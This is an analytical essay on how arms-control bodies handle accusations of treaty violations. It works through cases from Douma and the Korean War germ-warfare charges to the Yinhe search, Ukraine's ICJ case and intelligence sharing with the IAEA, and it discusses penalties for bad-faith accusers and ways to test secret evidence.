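According to Arias (2025), in *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, the Fact-Finding Mission could not assign blame because the Syrian government had asked that it not do so. The joint OPCW-UN team attributed four attacks to Syrian government forces and three to the Islamic State. By June 2025, its successor had attributed five attacks to the government and one to the Islamic State.

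Russia voted to create the joint team in 2015 but vetoed its renewal in 2017. When OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible instead, Russia objected that the chemical treaty did not allow this and that only the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, could assign blame. Arias, then the OPCW's head, replied that a ban on chemical weapons requires holding users accountable, and that the members' conference had given the secretariat a mandate to identify them. Russia had a legal argument, because no clause in the treaty plainly creates such a team. But accepting that argument would have allowed Russia, the accused state's closest ally, to block any official finding of who was responsible.

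Russia also criticised the investigators' methods. After a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the Fact-Finding Mission considered the site too dangerous to visit and relied partly on samples that other people had collected, which left a gap in the chain of custody. However, samples that the Syrian government itself supplied from the site also contained sarin, which made it hard to argue that the government's enemies had faked the result.

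### The dispute over Douma

The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government for the chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. Russia said that the attack was staged and accused Britain of helping. OPCW inspectors reached the site two weeks after the attack. In March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

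Leaked documents then revealed that some OPCW staff disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had examined the two gas cylinders in Douma, thought someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on an early draft of the report, complained that managers had changed it in misleading ways. He objected that the revised draft described levels of chlorinated compounds as high when many samples had only traces. Toxicologists the team consulted in June 2018 had also doubted that chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms. To the critics, it looked as though the OPCW had suppressed evidence that would embarrass the three governments that had bombed Syria over the attack.

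An OPCW inquiry into the leaks reported in February 2020 that neither man had known all the evidence. Henderson had assisted the Fact-Finding Mission but was not a member of it. Whelan had not gone to Douma and had left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis. The OPCW said it had since consulted outside engineers and toxicologists, and it stood by its conclusion.

That reply did not satisfy the critics, who wanted the OPCW to let the original inspectors debate the science with its experts. Bustani agreed with them. When Russia invited him to address the Security Council in October 2020, Western members won a vote to keep him from speaking, which only helped the critics' claim of a cover-up.

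In January 2023, the Investigation and Identification Team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people. The team had modelled how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread. It had also investigated the theory that the attack was staged, but found no solid evidence for it. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told AFP that officials had pressured them into denying that a chemical attack took place. In 2025, the OPCW said its work in Syria had confirmed that the old government tried to mislead it about the country's chemical weapons programme.

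The evidence for a chlorine attack by the Syrian government is now much stronger than the evidence for a staged one. But the leaks exposed a fault in how the OPCW handled disagreement. If it had published the dissenting opinions in 2019, with its reasons for rejecting them, the leaks would have been far less damaging. It may have been reluctant to publish them because hostile governments were already looking for ways to discredit it. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. Disinformation campaigns against the organisation continue, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*.

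### Korea, where the accusers chose the investigators

During the Korean War, no standing secretariat existed to examine the germ warfare charges, and the accusers refused every neutral substitute. In February 1952, North Korea and China claimed that American aircraft were dropping insects infected with plague and other diseases. The United States denied it and asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate. China and North Korea rejected both the Red Cross and the World Health Organization. That July, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for a Red Cross inquiry. The UN General Assembly set up a five-country commission in 1953, but the accusers never let it in.

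China and North Korea invited their own investigators instead. In the summer of 1952, Joseph Needham, a British biochemist and historian of Chinese science, led a group of scientists there on behalf of the Soviet-backed World Peace Council. Their report of more than 600 pages concluded that the United States had used biological weapons. But the group had relied on specimens, witnesses and captured American airmen that its hosts provided, and it could not establish where the insects had come from. The airmen withdrew their confessions after they returned home.

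The charge had some plausibility on its face because the United States had a secret biological weapons programme and, in exchange for their data, had shielded Japanese scientists from prosecution for wartime germ experiments on prisoners. Without an investigation that both sides accepted, people tended to believe whichever government they already trusted.

The strongest evidence against the accusers came in 1998, when the historians Kathryn Weathersby and Milton Leitenberg published translations and an analysis of 12 Soviet documents from 1952 and 1953, including the message that called the accusations fictitious. In one document, a Soviet official describes how North Koreans and their Soviet advisers created false plague areas. Another adviser had proposed infecting prisoners awaiting execution.

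Some writers still reject this evidence. A Japanese newspaper obtained handwritten copies of the documents, made in a closed Moscow archive, and outside historians have not been able to check the originals. Soviet leaders were also fighting for power after Stalin's death in March 1953, so an official might have invented a scandal to ruin a rival. The Canadian historians Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman argued in a 1998 book that the United States had used biological weapons. Others point to intercepted messages, since declassified by the CIA, in which Chinese and North Korean units reported germ attacks to one another. Troops would have had little reason to do this in private if they knew the attacks were invented.

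The intercepts are easier to explain than the Soviet documents, because they show only that some soldiers believed the attacks had happened. The memoir of Wu Zhili, the Chinese army doctor who later admitted that the evidence was faked, says soldiers first reported insects on the snow in apparent good faith. Chinese leaders made the charge public before specialists had confirmed it, and people in the field then produced evidence to support it. On this account, the accusation began as a mistake and became a deliberate falsehood. The memoir and the Soviet files independently point to fabrication, so together they are strong evidence even without the originals.

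A neutral team could have tested the insects and looked for cases of plague while the evidence was fresh. Historians now have to judge the charge from copied files, one doctor's recollections and intercepted radio messages.

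## What happens to a state that accuses in bad faith?

The chemical weapons treaty and the test-ban treaty both provide for penalties against a state that accuses another in bad faith, but no state has received one. To impose a penalty, a council would have to judge the accuser's motives, which an inspection does not reveal. A penalty heavy enough to deter bad-faith accusations could also deter a government from making an honest accusation when it cannot show its evidence.

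### The penalties on paper

If the Chemical Weapons Convention's executive council finds that a state abused its right to request a challenge inspection, Article IX, paragraph 23 requires the council to "examine whether" that state should bear "any of the financial implications". The council could therefore find abuse and still charge the state nothing. A finding of abuse needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 of the 41 members, so any 14 can prevent it by withholding their votes.

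The article does not define abuse or say how to calculate the bill. China's *Challenge Inspection* (2008), a position paper for a review conference, listed the "punishment of abuse" among the questions members had still not settled 11 years after the treaty took effect. China also argued that abusing the right to an inspection is itself a violation of the treaty. Under that reading, the council could go beyond charging costs and ask the full membership to restrict the accuser's rights, as it could for any other violator.

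Under Article IV, paragraph 67 of *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the council can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, and suspend its right to sit on the council. The treaty sets no maximum length for either suspension.

The two treaties attach their penalties to different events:

| What happens | Chemical treaty | Test-ban treaty |
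|---|---|---|
| The council refuses the request as frivolous or abusive | No penalty listed | Costs and both suspensions |
| The council ends the inspection early for the same reason | No such procedure | Costs and both suspensions |
| The inspection runs its course and the council then finds abuse | A possible share of the cost, and general measures | General measures only |
| The accuser makes its charge in public and requests nothing | No penalty listed | No penalty listed |

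Oddly, under the chemical treaty (first row), a state pays nothing if its request is so poor that 31 members vote to stop it, but could have to pay if a slightly better request leads to an inspection.

Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection request can fail without anyone judging it abusive. It needs votes from at least 30 of the council's 51 members, and many members who withhold support may simply find the evidence weak. Calling the request frivolous or abusive would presumably take 34 votes, the council's usual majority for decisions of substance.

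A state suspended from requesting inspections can also easily get around the penalty by having an ally make the next request. This is partly useful, because the suspended state may have the best satellites and seismometers of any member, and its evidence would otherwise go unused. Losing a council seat would probably hurt a great power more, because the treaty reserves some seats for states with large nuclear capabilities, and those states would normally expect to keep them.

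Neither treaty's penalties have been tested. No state has requested a challenge inspection, and the test-ban treaty's inspection rules cannot be applied to any allegation because the treaty is not in force (CAPSS, 2026). Accusers have instead made their charges at press conferences and diplomatic meetings. Iran tried to discourage this when it joined the chemical treaty in 1997, declaring that accusations made before the OPCW had determined non-compliance would "seriously undermine the Convention" (United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*). But one member's declaration does not bind the others, and a binding ban on public accusations would mostly protect violators, since no challenge inspection has ever led to a determination against a state.

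### What an empty inspection leaves open

An inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence that the accuser lied. In a hypothetical set of 100 inspection requests, 60 concern real violations, 25 are honest mistakes and 15 are bluffs about sites the accuser knows to be clean. If inspectors miss 30% of real violations, they will find nothing in 18 of the 60 sound cases and in all 40 of the others. Honest governments made 43 of those 58 requests, so a council that punished every accuser whose inspection found nothing would be wrong about three-quarters of the time. Even if inspectors missed no violations, the council would be wrong in 25 of 40 cases.

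To establish bad faith, the council needs evidence about the accuser as well as the site. The best evidence is in the accuser's own files, which outsiders seldom see. The 1953 Soviet message that called the Korean germ warfare charges fictitious became public only in 1998. The IAEA exposed the Niger documents as forgeries within weeks, but that did not show what Bush or Cheney believed about them.

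Frivolousness is easier to judge than motive, because a council can read what the accuser submitted and ask whether a sensible government would have acted on it. This works only if the accuser submits its real evidence, and a government protecting an informant may withhold it.

### The voyage of the *Yinhe*

In July 1993, American intelligence agencies concluded that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying two chemicals to Iran: thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which is used in nerve gas. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled that officials thought the intelligence was "solid gold" (interview excerpted in van Heijst, *Spy vs. Spy*, 2018). The United States waited until the ship had left Chinese ports before raising the matter with China, because the CIA feared the Chinese would otherwise get rid of the evidence.

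China denied the charge. According to Tkacik, customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the *Yinhe*'s cargo list but could not open it because the containers stood too close together. American warships and aircraft then followed the ship towards the Gulf. China's Foreign Ministry said it had proposed a third-party inspection on 4 August, that the United States had at first refused, and that the ship drifted for more than 20 days while its crew ran short of fresh water.

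The search finally took place at the Saudi port of Dammam. The Americans went straight to the container they wanted, Tkacik recalled, and found toys and ballpoint pens. The inspectors then searched the rest of the cargo, which took ten days in all. On 4 September, representatives of China, Saudi Arabia and the United States certified that the chemicals were not on board, according to a New York Times report that appears in Arms Control Wonk's *The Yinhe Incident* (2008).

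China demanded a public apology and $13 million for the search of the Yinhe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search* reports that managers of the state shipping line put the loss at $12.93 million and would not rule out going to court. The United States refused to apologise. Its officials said they had sincerely believed several separate sources, all of which were wrong. Officials in Washington discussed whether they owed anything, but the United States appears to have paid nothing.

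Nobody outside the two governments knows what went wrong. Some American officials suspected that China had set a trap, noting that China had made the dispute public first. Others suggested that the crew had thrown the chemicals overboard, which the shipping line called "absolutely impossible". The Stanford University News Service reported a different account from Hua Di, a Chinese researcher at Stanford. He said that somebody in China had intended to export the chemicals without the government's knowledge, and that Beijing found out by intercepting an American agent's report. If so, the United States was right that an export had been planned but wrong that the chemicals were on the ship. In 2001, Tkacik still could not say whether the United States had been deliberately deceived or had just been unlucky.

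The United States probably believed its 1993 claim that the Chinese ship Yinhe was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. A government that knew the claim was false would hardly have insisted on opening the ship's containers in front of Chinese officials. An accuser's willingness to have its claim checked is some evidence of sincerity, and councils could give it weight. China and North Korea did badly by this test during the Korean War, when they accused the United States of germ warfare but refused every neutral investigator.

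The United States did suffer consequences, though no treaty imposed them. The Chinese government immediately used the affair to cast doubt on a separate American claim that China had sent missile parts to Pakistan, a claim that had already led to trade sanctions. Tkacik said that from then on, Chinese officials brought up the *Yinhe* whenever Americans cited intelligence. This informal penalty was poorly targeted because it cast doubt on later accusations whether or not they were true, and van Heijst observes that China's record on the spread of weapons was still highly problematic at the time.

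### Did the *Yinhe* turn China against inspections?

After the search, China's Foreign Ministry noted that the chemical weapons treaty's verification system did not exist yet, and asked what would become of justice and sovereign equality if the world tolerated a "self-styled world cop".

But China had worried about abuse before the incident. When it signed the treaty in January 1993, six months before the *Yinhe* accusation, it declared that states should not abuse challenge inspections in ways that harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. When it ratified in April 1997, it repeated the warning and added that it was "firmly opposed to any act of abusing the verification provisions" that endangered its sovereignty and security. The 2008 position paper went further and called for abusers to be penalized.

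China's language therefore hardened after 1993, possibly because of the *Yinhe* incident. However, none of these three documents mentions the ship, and Pakistan, which had no comparable experience at sea, made a very similar declaration in 1997, saying that it would "never allow its sovereignty and national security to be compromised". The evidence supports only the claim that the incident gave China a vivid example for a position it already held.

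### Asking a court to clear your name

An accused state can also sue its accuser. Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 partly by alleging that Ukraine was committing genocide in its eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. Two days after the invasion began, Ukraine's Foreign Ministry called the allegations "false and offensive" and a pretext for aggression, and within hours Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice, according to the court's summary (International Court of Justice, 2024).

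The court can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Russia and Ukraine had both joined the Genocide Convention, which has a clause that lets the court settle disputes about how the convention applies. Ukraine used that clause in an unusual way, asking the court to declare that Ukraine had not committed genocide and that Russia's use of force on the basis of the allegation was unlawful. It did not allege that Russia had committed genocide.

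In March 2022, the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence to support Russia's allegation of genocide in Ukraine and ordered Russia to suspend its military operations there, but Russia ignored the order.

On 2 February 2024, the court ruled that it could decide Ukraine's request for a declaration that there is no credible evidence that Ukraine committed genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk. It ruled that it could not decide the claims about Russia's use of force. The court reasoned that even if Russia had alleged genocide in bad faith and used the allegation as a pretext, that would not in itself violate the Genocide Convention. Other rules of international law forbid aggression, but Ukraine had no way to bring Russia before the court under them.

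Under the ruling, the accused state can still clear its name, but it cannot have this court condemn the accuser. If Ukraine wins what remains of the case, the judges will have found that the charge lacks credible evidence, without finding that Russia knew this.

Russia has since become a claimant too. In November 2024, it submitted counter-claims that Ukraine had violated the convention, according to the International Court of Justice's *Counter-claims made by the Russian Federation* (2025). In December 2025, the court admitted eight of them by 11 votes to 4, as Ruseishvili and Solomakha report in *ICJ’s Recent Order in Ukraine v. Russia Genocide Case* (2026). Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights organisation, criticised the order in a memorandum and argued that Russia had weaponised the claims. ZN.UA's *Russia’s Counterclaim at the International Court of Justice* stresses that the order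 is procedural, so the judges have not endorsed any of Russia's allegations.

The counter-claims help Russia keep making the charge, but they also require it to support the charge with evidence that Ukraine can answer, which it did not have to do at press conferences. The court gave Ukraine until 7 December 2026 to reply and Russia until 7 December 2027 to respond. A final judgment is therefore unlikely before 2028, six years after the invasion.

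Arms control treaties offer an accused state less than the Genocide Convention does. The test-ban treaty allows members to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only "by mutual consent", so an accuser could keep its charge out of court by refusing. To give accused states a remedy in court, a treaty would need a clause letting them sue without the accuser's agreement. It would also need to make a bad-faith accusation itself a breach. The Genocide Convention has no such rule, which is why the larger part of Ukraine's case failed.

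### How large would a penalty have to be?

Suppose a bluff brings the accuser a political gain of 10 units, and the council has a 20% chance of judging it abusive. If the accuser keeps its gain either way, a penalty of *P* deters the bluff only if 0.2 × *P* is greater than 10, so *P* must be above 50.

An honest accuser faces the same penalty if the council wrongly finds that it acted in bad faith. If the chance of that is 10%, its expected loss is more than 0.1 × 50, or 5 units. The accuser will stay silent about a violation if exposing it is worth less to the accuser than that loss.

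In general, if *G* is the gain from bluffing, *p* the chance that the council catches a bluff, and *q* the chance that it wrongly condemns an honest accuser, the penalty must exceed *G*/*p* to deter bluffing, and the honest accuser's expected penalty then exceeds *G* × *q*/*p*. The ratio *q*/*p* depends on how well the council can tell honest accusers from bluffers, and changing the size of the penalty cannot improve it.

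| | Chance of catching a bluff | Chance of condemning an honest accuser | Penalty needed (above) | Honest accuser's expected cost (above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest accuser shows its evidence | 20% | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Honest accuser cannot show its evidence | 20% | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Its silence makes it look worse than a bluffer | 20% | 30% | 50 | 15 |
| The council judges much more accurately | 50% | 5% | 20 | 1 |

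In the second row, the council cannot distinguish an honest accuser with secret evidence from a bluffer, so the penalty falls equally on both. The third row could arise if a bluffer showed the council forged documents while an honest accuser had to keep its real ones secret. Better judgement by the council, as in the last row, lowers both the penalty needed for deterrence and the risk to an honest accuser.

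The calculation makes penalties look better than they would be in practice. An accuser bears the whole penalty but gets only part of the benefit of exposing a violation. If exposure is worth 40 units to all the treaty's members together but only 2 to the accuser, an expected penalty of 5 will keep the accuser quiet, and the members will lose far more than the penalty was meant to save. A bluffer keeps most of its gain, so the same penalty deters it less.

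The gain of 10 is also modest. A government that wants a pretext for war might gain 1,000, and the penalty would then have to exceed 5,000. No treaty body could impose a penalty near that size on a great power. Both kinds of accuser can also avoid the penalty by accusing publicly instead of requesting an inspection.

A heavy penalty is most likely to deter a sound accusation when the evidence is secret, the accuser has little of its own at stake, and the accuser is too weak to ignore the council. A small country that learns of a neighbour's weapons plant from a single informant meets all three conditions.

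### Cheaper penalties

The mildest option is to make the requesting state share the cost of the inspection, which works better if the council does not have to judge motives. A treaty could charge that state a fixed amount whenever inspectors find nothing. A bluffer who accuses a clean site would then always pay, while an honest accuser whose requests turn up a violation 60% of the time would pay in 40% of cases. A charge just over 10 would deter a bluff worth 10 and cost the honest accuser just over 4 on average, compared with 5 in the original example. This average would be the same even if the accuser could not reveal its evidence, because the charge depends only on what the inspectors find.

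That result depends on how often inspectors find real violations. If violators hid evidence so well that 70% of honest requests found nothing, the expected cost would rise above 7, and accusers would be penalized for the violators' success at hiding it. A flat charge would also deter poor countries from requesting inspections while hardly affecting rich ones. Scaling the charge to each state's contributions would help, but it could be hard to collect. The United States, for example, already owes the OPCW far more than its share of one inspection would be.

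A required retraction would be a lighter burden on an honest accuser. The state would have to tell the same audience that heard the charge that inspectors had found nothing to support it. The *Yinhe* settlement came close to this. The United States agreed to tell the governments of the ship's remaining ports the inspection's result and to help the ship enter those ports smoothly, but still refused to apologise. Such a statement is easier to obtain than an admission of wrongdoing, and it makes a pretext less useful, but only if it comes before the accuser has acted.

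Governments may still be slow to correct a false accusation. The CIA took until November 1997 to say that the August event near Novaya Zemlya was not a nuclear explosion. A treaty could avoid the delay by having the technical secretariat issue the correction if the accuser has not done so within, say, 30 days.

With a public record of past accusations, a state would face no penalty for one failed accusation and its credibility could survive a second, but repeated failures would mark it as a probable bluffer. Suppose that one accuser in ten is a bluffer who always accuses clean sites, and that inspections requested by honest accusers find nothing 40% of the time. After one empty inspection, the chance that the accuser is a bluffer rises from 10% to 22%. After three in a row it is 63%, and after five it is 92%. These figures assume that each failure is independent, which would be wrong if one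 bad informant had supplied all the reports.

A record of states' accusations would have to include those made in public, since no challenge inspection has taken place in 29 years. Somebody would have to enter the outcomes, and many cases, such as the alleged Chinese test in 2020, would have to be marked "unresolved". But accusers already have reputations, and their opponents choose which cases to remember. After 1993, China could cite the *Yinhe* and leave out any American charge that had proved true, which a complete record would have included.

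## How can secret evidence be tested without being published?

An accuser can show its secret evidence to a few trusted people, who check it and report only their conclusions. Or it can use the evidence to tell inspectors where to look, so that their findings replace it. The second method is more convincing because nobody has to trust an unseen informant, but it fails if the accused state keeps the inspectors out.

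### The disclosure dilemma

A government that learns of a violation by spying may say nothing, because revealing what it knows could show the violator how it found out. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an international organisation that can keep secrets can ease this problem. The government shares the information in confidence, and the organisation's staff check it, act on it and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details.

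The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia is one example in Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in Bosnia, the people responsible went back and scattered the remains. The tribunal later adopted rules to protect confidential information. The United States, which had been withholding intelligence, then shared some that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

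Governments often try to publish a conclusion without revealing how they reached it. Carnegie and Carson argue that the missing details are often the ones others would need to check the claim, and that an accuser with an obvious interest in the outcome will not be believed without them. Sharing the details only with close allies doesn't help much either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

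Governments sometimes decide that the benefits of making intelligence public outweigh the drawbacks, as the United States and Britain did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In *The Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire welcome this use of intelligence but warn that it carries risks.

To test their theory, Carnegie and Carson collected data on the intelligence that governments disclosed to the IAEA and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. The IAEA began accepting intelligence from its members in the early 1990s, after missing a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and improved its protection of secrets. Carnegie and Carson found that these improvements led governments to share more intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

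The first result is easier to believe than the second. The reforms came just as the Cold War ended, which changed governments' willingness to cooperate and their reasons for wanting a bomb. Carnegie and Carson consider this explanation, but no statistical method can fully separate two things that happened at once. A fall in *suspected* facilities could also mean that some states had become better at hiding them. Finally, the study measured how much intelligence governments shared, not how much of it was true, and an organisation that keeps secrets well is as useful to a government with a forged document as to one with a real informant.

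Carnegie and Carson also warn that governments choose what to share, so those with the best intelligence can turn the "spigot" on and off and steer inspectors towards their rivals. The United States shares more with the IAEA than any other country does. According to Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, this has brought more scrutiny to Iran than to American allies such as Pakistan. Pakistan is a poor comparison, because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA has no right to search it for a weapons programme. The worry is still reasonable, because an accuser with a selfish motive can single out its enemies without inventing evidence, by withholding what it knows about its friends.

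### What inspectors and spies each do well

Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that inspectors and intelligence agencies need each other. States accept inspectors as legitimate and so let them onto their territory, where they can check declared activities and confirm or disprove a charge of secret activities. Intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first sign that something is hidden. Acton concludes that sharing information is risky for both sides but essential for verifying arms control agreements.

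One risk is that a country that gives inspectors intelligence will use the inspections to spy. In the 1990s, UN inspectors searching for Iraq's banned weapons relied heavily on help from American intelligence. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and the reports gave the charge some support. The Security Council replaced the inspection body later that year.

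An organisation can therefore receive intelligence safely from a state only if it gives that state no more information in return than all its members get. This is frustrating for the accusing state, which would like to know whether its informant was right, and it is difficult to enforce when some inspectors come from that state's government.

### North Korea: photographs in the boardroom

The IAEA's first major test of shared intelligence came in North Korea. In May 1992, the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratory analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions. In a PNNL training session, one of the inspectors recalled that the North Koreans had not noticed how much the agency's technical abilities had grown because of Iraq.

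The other half of the evidence came from American satellite photographs of two places near the plant that looked like stores for nuclear waste. North Korea had since covered one of them with earth and trees. Waste from those sites could have shown how much plutonium the country had really made. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Watchdog Targets North Korea* reported that IAEA officials based their suspicions on both the inspectors' findings and the American images.

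Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, first proposed that officials visit the sites informally, which he thought would be "less dramatic" than a special inspection, according to the IAEA's text of his briefing to the Security Council. The IAEA requests special inspections outside its normal routine, and it had never requested one at an undeclared site. When a mission to Pyongyang in January 1993 failed to get agreement, Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February. North Korea refused access but offered to keep discussing the inconsistencies, according to the United Nations.

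On 22 February, the agency's staff showed the American photographs to the Board of Governors in a closed session. This let 35 governments, some of them friendly to North Korea, see some of what American satellites could do. Three days later, the Board called on North Korea to cooperate fully. North Korea objected that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile country, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

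The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, as an IAEA fact sheet records. A week later the agency offered to protect any military secrets at the two sites but received no response, according to an IAEA report to its members. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Agrees to Inspection of 7 Nuclear Sites* reports that North Korea agreed the following year to inspections that covered its seven declared installations but left out both suspected waste sites.

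North Korea could dismiss the photographs as an enemy's work, but the samples came from its own plant, which is probably why the accusation held up so well. The photographs showed the inspectors where to look, but their laboratories already had evidence of a false declaration, and the Board could have judged that evidence without trusting the United States.

### Syria: intelligence that came too late

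Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert on 6 September 2007. The United States did not brief the IAEA on the target until 24 April 2008, although it had photographs taken inside the building that appeared to show a nuclear reactor. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, criticised Israel for bombing before inspectors could check the site, and deplored the delay in giving the agency the information.

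By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium in samples from the site, and later at a research reactor near Damascus. Syria blamed Israeli bombs for the particles at the bombed site. It then declared that site and three others military and refused further visits, although its agreement with the IAEA made no exception for military sites. In May 2011, the agency concluded that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor.

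The accusation was sound, but the verdict took nearly four years and was still qualified with the word "likely". Inspectors could have settled the question in the summer of 2007 by going inside the building.

Protecting sources was only part of the reason the two governments waited. According to President George W. Bush's memoir, he suggested a diplomatic approach, but Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted the reactor destroyed. Israel feared that Syria would start the reactor if it learned of the discovery, and that an attack could then spread radioactive material. Perfect confidentiality at the IAEA could have helped protect sources, but it could not have removed that fear, because a request to inspect a secret building reveals that someone knows about it.

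### Iran: documents the accused could not keep

The papers that the IAEA called the "alleged studies" reached Western intelligence agencies in 2004, and the United States briefed the IAEA on them in 2005. If genuine, they showed that Iran had been working on a bomb. They described a project to convert uranium, tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's nose cone, apparently to hold a nuclear warhead.

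The governments that supplied the documents limited what Iran could see. Inspectors showed Iranian officials some of them, in several cases only on a screen, and could not hand over copies of others. In May 2008, the IAEA acknowledged that it did not have some of the documents it had based its conclusions on, so it could not give them to Iran. ElBaradei asked the suppliers to let him share more and complained that their restrictions made it harder to question Iran in detail.

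Iran called the documents forgeries. It admitted that some of the people and organisations named in them were real, and that it had worked on fast-acting detonators, but said this work was for civilian and conventional military purposes. It could hardly have rebutted them in much more detail, because a state that has never seen a whole document cannot check whether the letterhead is right or whether its supposed author was in the country when it was written.

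The IAEA looked for other facts that should be true if the documents were. It examined purchasing records and satellite images, interviewed members of a smuggling network that had supplied Iran, and spoke to a foreign explosives expert who had worked there. By November 2011, it had information from more than ten governments. It judged the information credible overall because different sources agreed on technical details, people and dates.

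This was serious work, but ten governments that exchange intelligence with one another may have far fewer than ten sources. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) adds that a government may degrade a photograph before handing it over to hide what its cameras can do, which makes the photograph harder to authenticate. Hibbs also describes how officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a document about nuclear explosive yields to the Associated Press in 2012. The IAEA had probably seen the document already, but it could not control what an accuser did with its own copy.

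Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, both former IAEA officials, complained that the agency had no established way to show such intelligence to the accused state or to the Board. Jenkins quotes them at length in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* and shares their concern, although he had represented one of the accusing states, as Britain's ambassador to the IAEA until 2006. He repeats a claim that the original documents came from a member of an exiled Iranian opposition group with a strong motive to forge them. He also wonders whether some government was tempted to fabricate supporting material in late 2007, when ElBaradei was close to settling the agency's other questions about Iran, but he concedes that nobody has proof of this.

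Rauf and Kelley wanted the IAEA to copy the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, under which the accuser presents its case to the executive council and the accused state replies. Russia's representative said the IAEA's staff should also disclose the origin of any outside information they used. Either rule would give the accused state a better hearing. But accusers would probably submit vague claims under the council model, and Russia's rule would make most intelligence unusable, since no agency will name an informant to the 35 governments on the IAEA's board.

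In December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of work relevant to developing a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003, and had continued some activities after that. In January 2018, Israeli agents took half a ton of files from a warehouse in Tehran. FDD (2019), an American think tank that opposed the 2015 nuclear agreement, reports that the files revealed facilities and equipment the IAEA had not known about. The files support the earlier documents, though a determined sceptic can object that they too came from an enemy of Iran.

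Inspectors could test one of Israel's leads without trusting Israel. In September 2018, Prime Minister Netanyahu said publicly that a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, stored nuclear equipment. Inspectors took samples there early the next year and found uranium particles that Iran never credibly explained. The particles were evidence by themselves, so it no longer mattered much whether Israel's documents were genuine. The warehouse became part of the Board's 2025 finding.

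### Curveball: an informant nobody could question

The same method could have stopped a false accusation against Iraq. In 1999, an Iraqi engineer named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi came to Germany and told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans codenamed him Curveball and passed summaries of what he said to American agencies, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them.

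Germany would not let the CIA interview him, and one reason it gave was that he disliked Americans. Only one American official appears to have met him before the war, and came away worried about his reliability. Some CIA officers also doubted him, and the Germans warned that they could not verify his story. But each agency that passed the story on left out a little more of this doubt, and on 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the Security Council as an eyewitness account.

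Powell said that other sources confirmed it. An American commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reported in 2005 that American military intelligence had already labelled one of those sources a fabricator. Colleagues had overlooked the warning. In his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, ElBaradei recalls that inspectors saw the presentation as mostly conjecture, while many other listeners found it compelling.

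Within days of the speech, UN inspectors went to the site of one of the supposed mobile laboratories. They found a wall where Curveball had said trucks drove in and out, and their samples showed no trace of biological weapons. These findings made no difference to the invasion, for the same reasons that the IAEA's exposure of the forged Niger documents made none. In 2011, Janabi admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made the story up to bring down Saddam Hussein.

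Several governments had the power to demand a proper interview, but none of them got one. An international body would be in a weaker position and would probably receive a summary of a summary, as the Americans did, with no way of knowing that the source had never faced hostile questioning.

### A tip is not proof

The simplest safeguard is a rule that inspectors may use intelligence to choose where to look but must base their findings on evidence they collect themselves. The Yugoslav tribunal had such a rule. A government could give the prosecutor information in confidence, solely to generate new evidence, and the prosecutor could not reveal the information or its source without that government's consent. For example, if an intercepted call mentioned a grave, the court would hear about the grave from the people who dug it up.

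An arms control treaty could apply the rule in this order:

1. The accuser gives the secretariat a specific claim that inspectors can check, such as a building and what it contains.
2. The secretariat compares the claim with evidence of its own and asks the accuser about any conflict.
3. Inspectors visit the site and collect evidence that they can describe openly.
4. The body that decides on a breach sees only that evidence.

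The rule removes most of a forgery's value. A false tip might still get inspectors into a building, which may be all a spy wants, but it cannot produce a finding. However, the rule also means a state can escape a finding by refusing entry, as North Korea tried to do. A treaty can address this by treating refusal as a breach, which can be proved without secret evidence.

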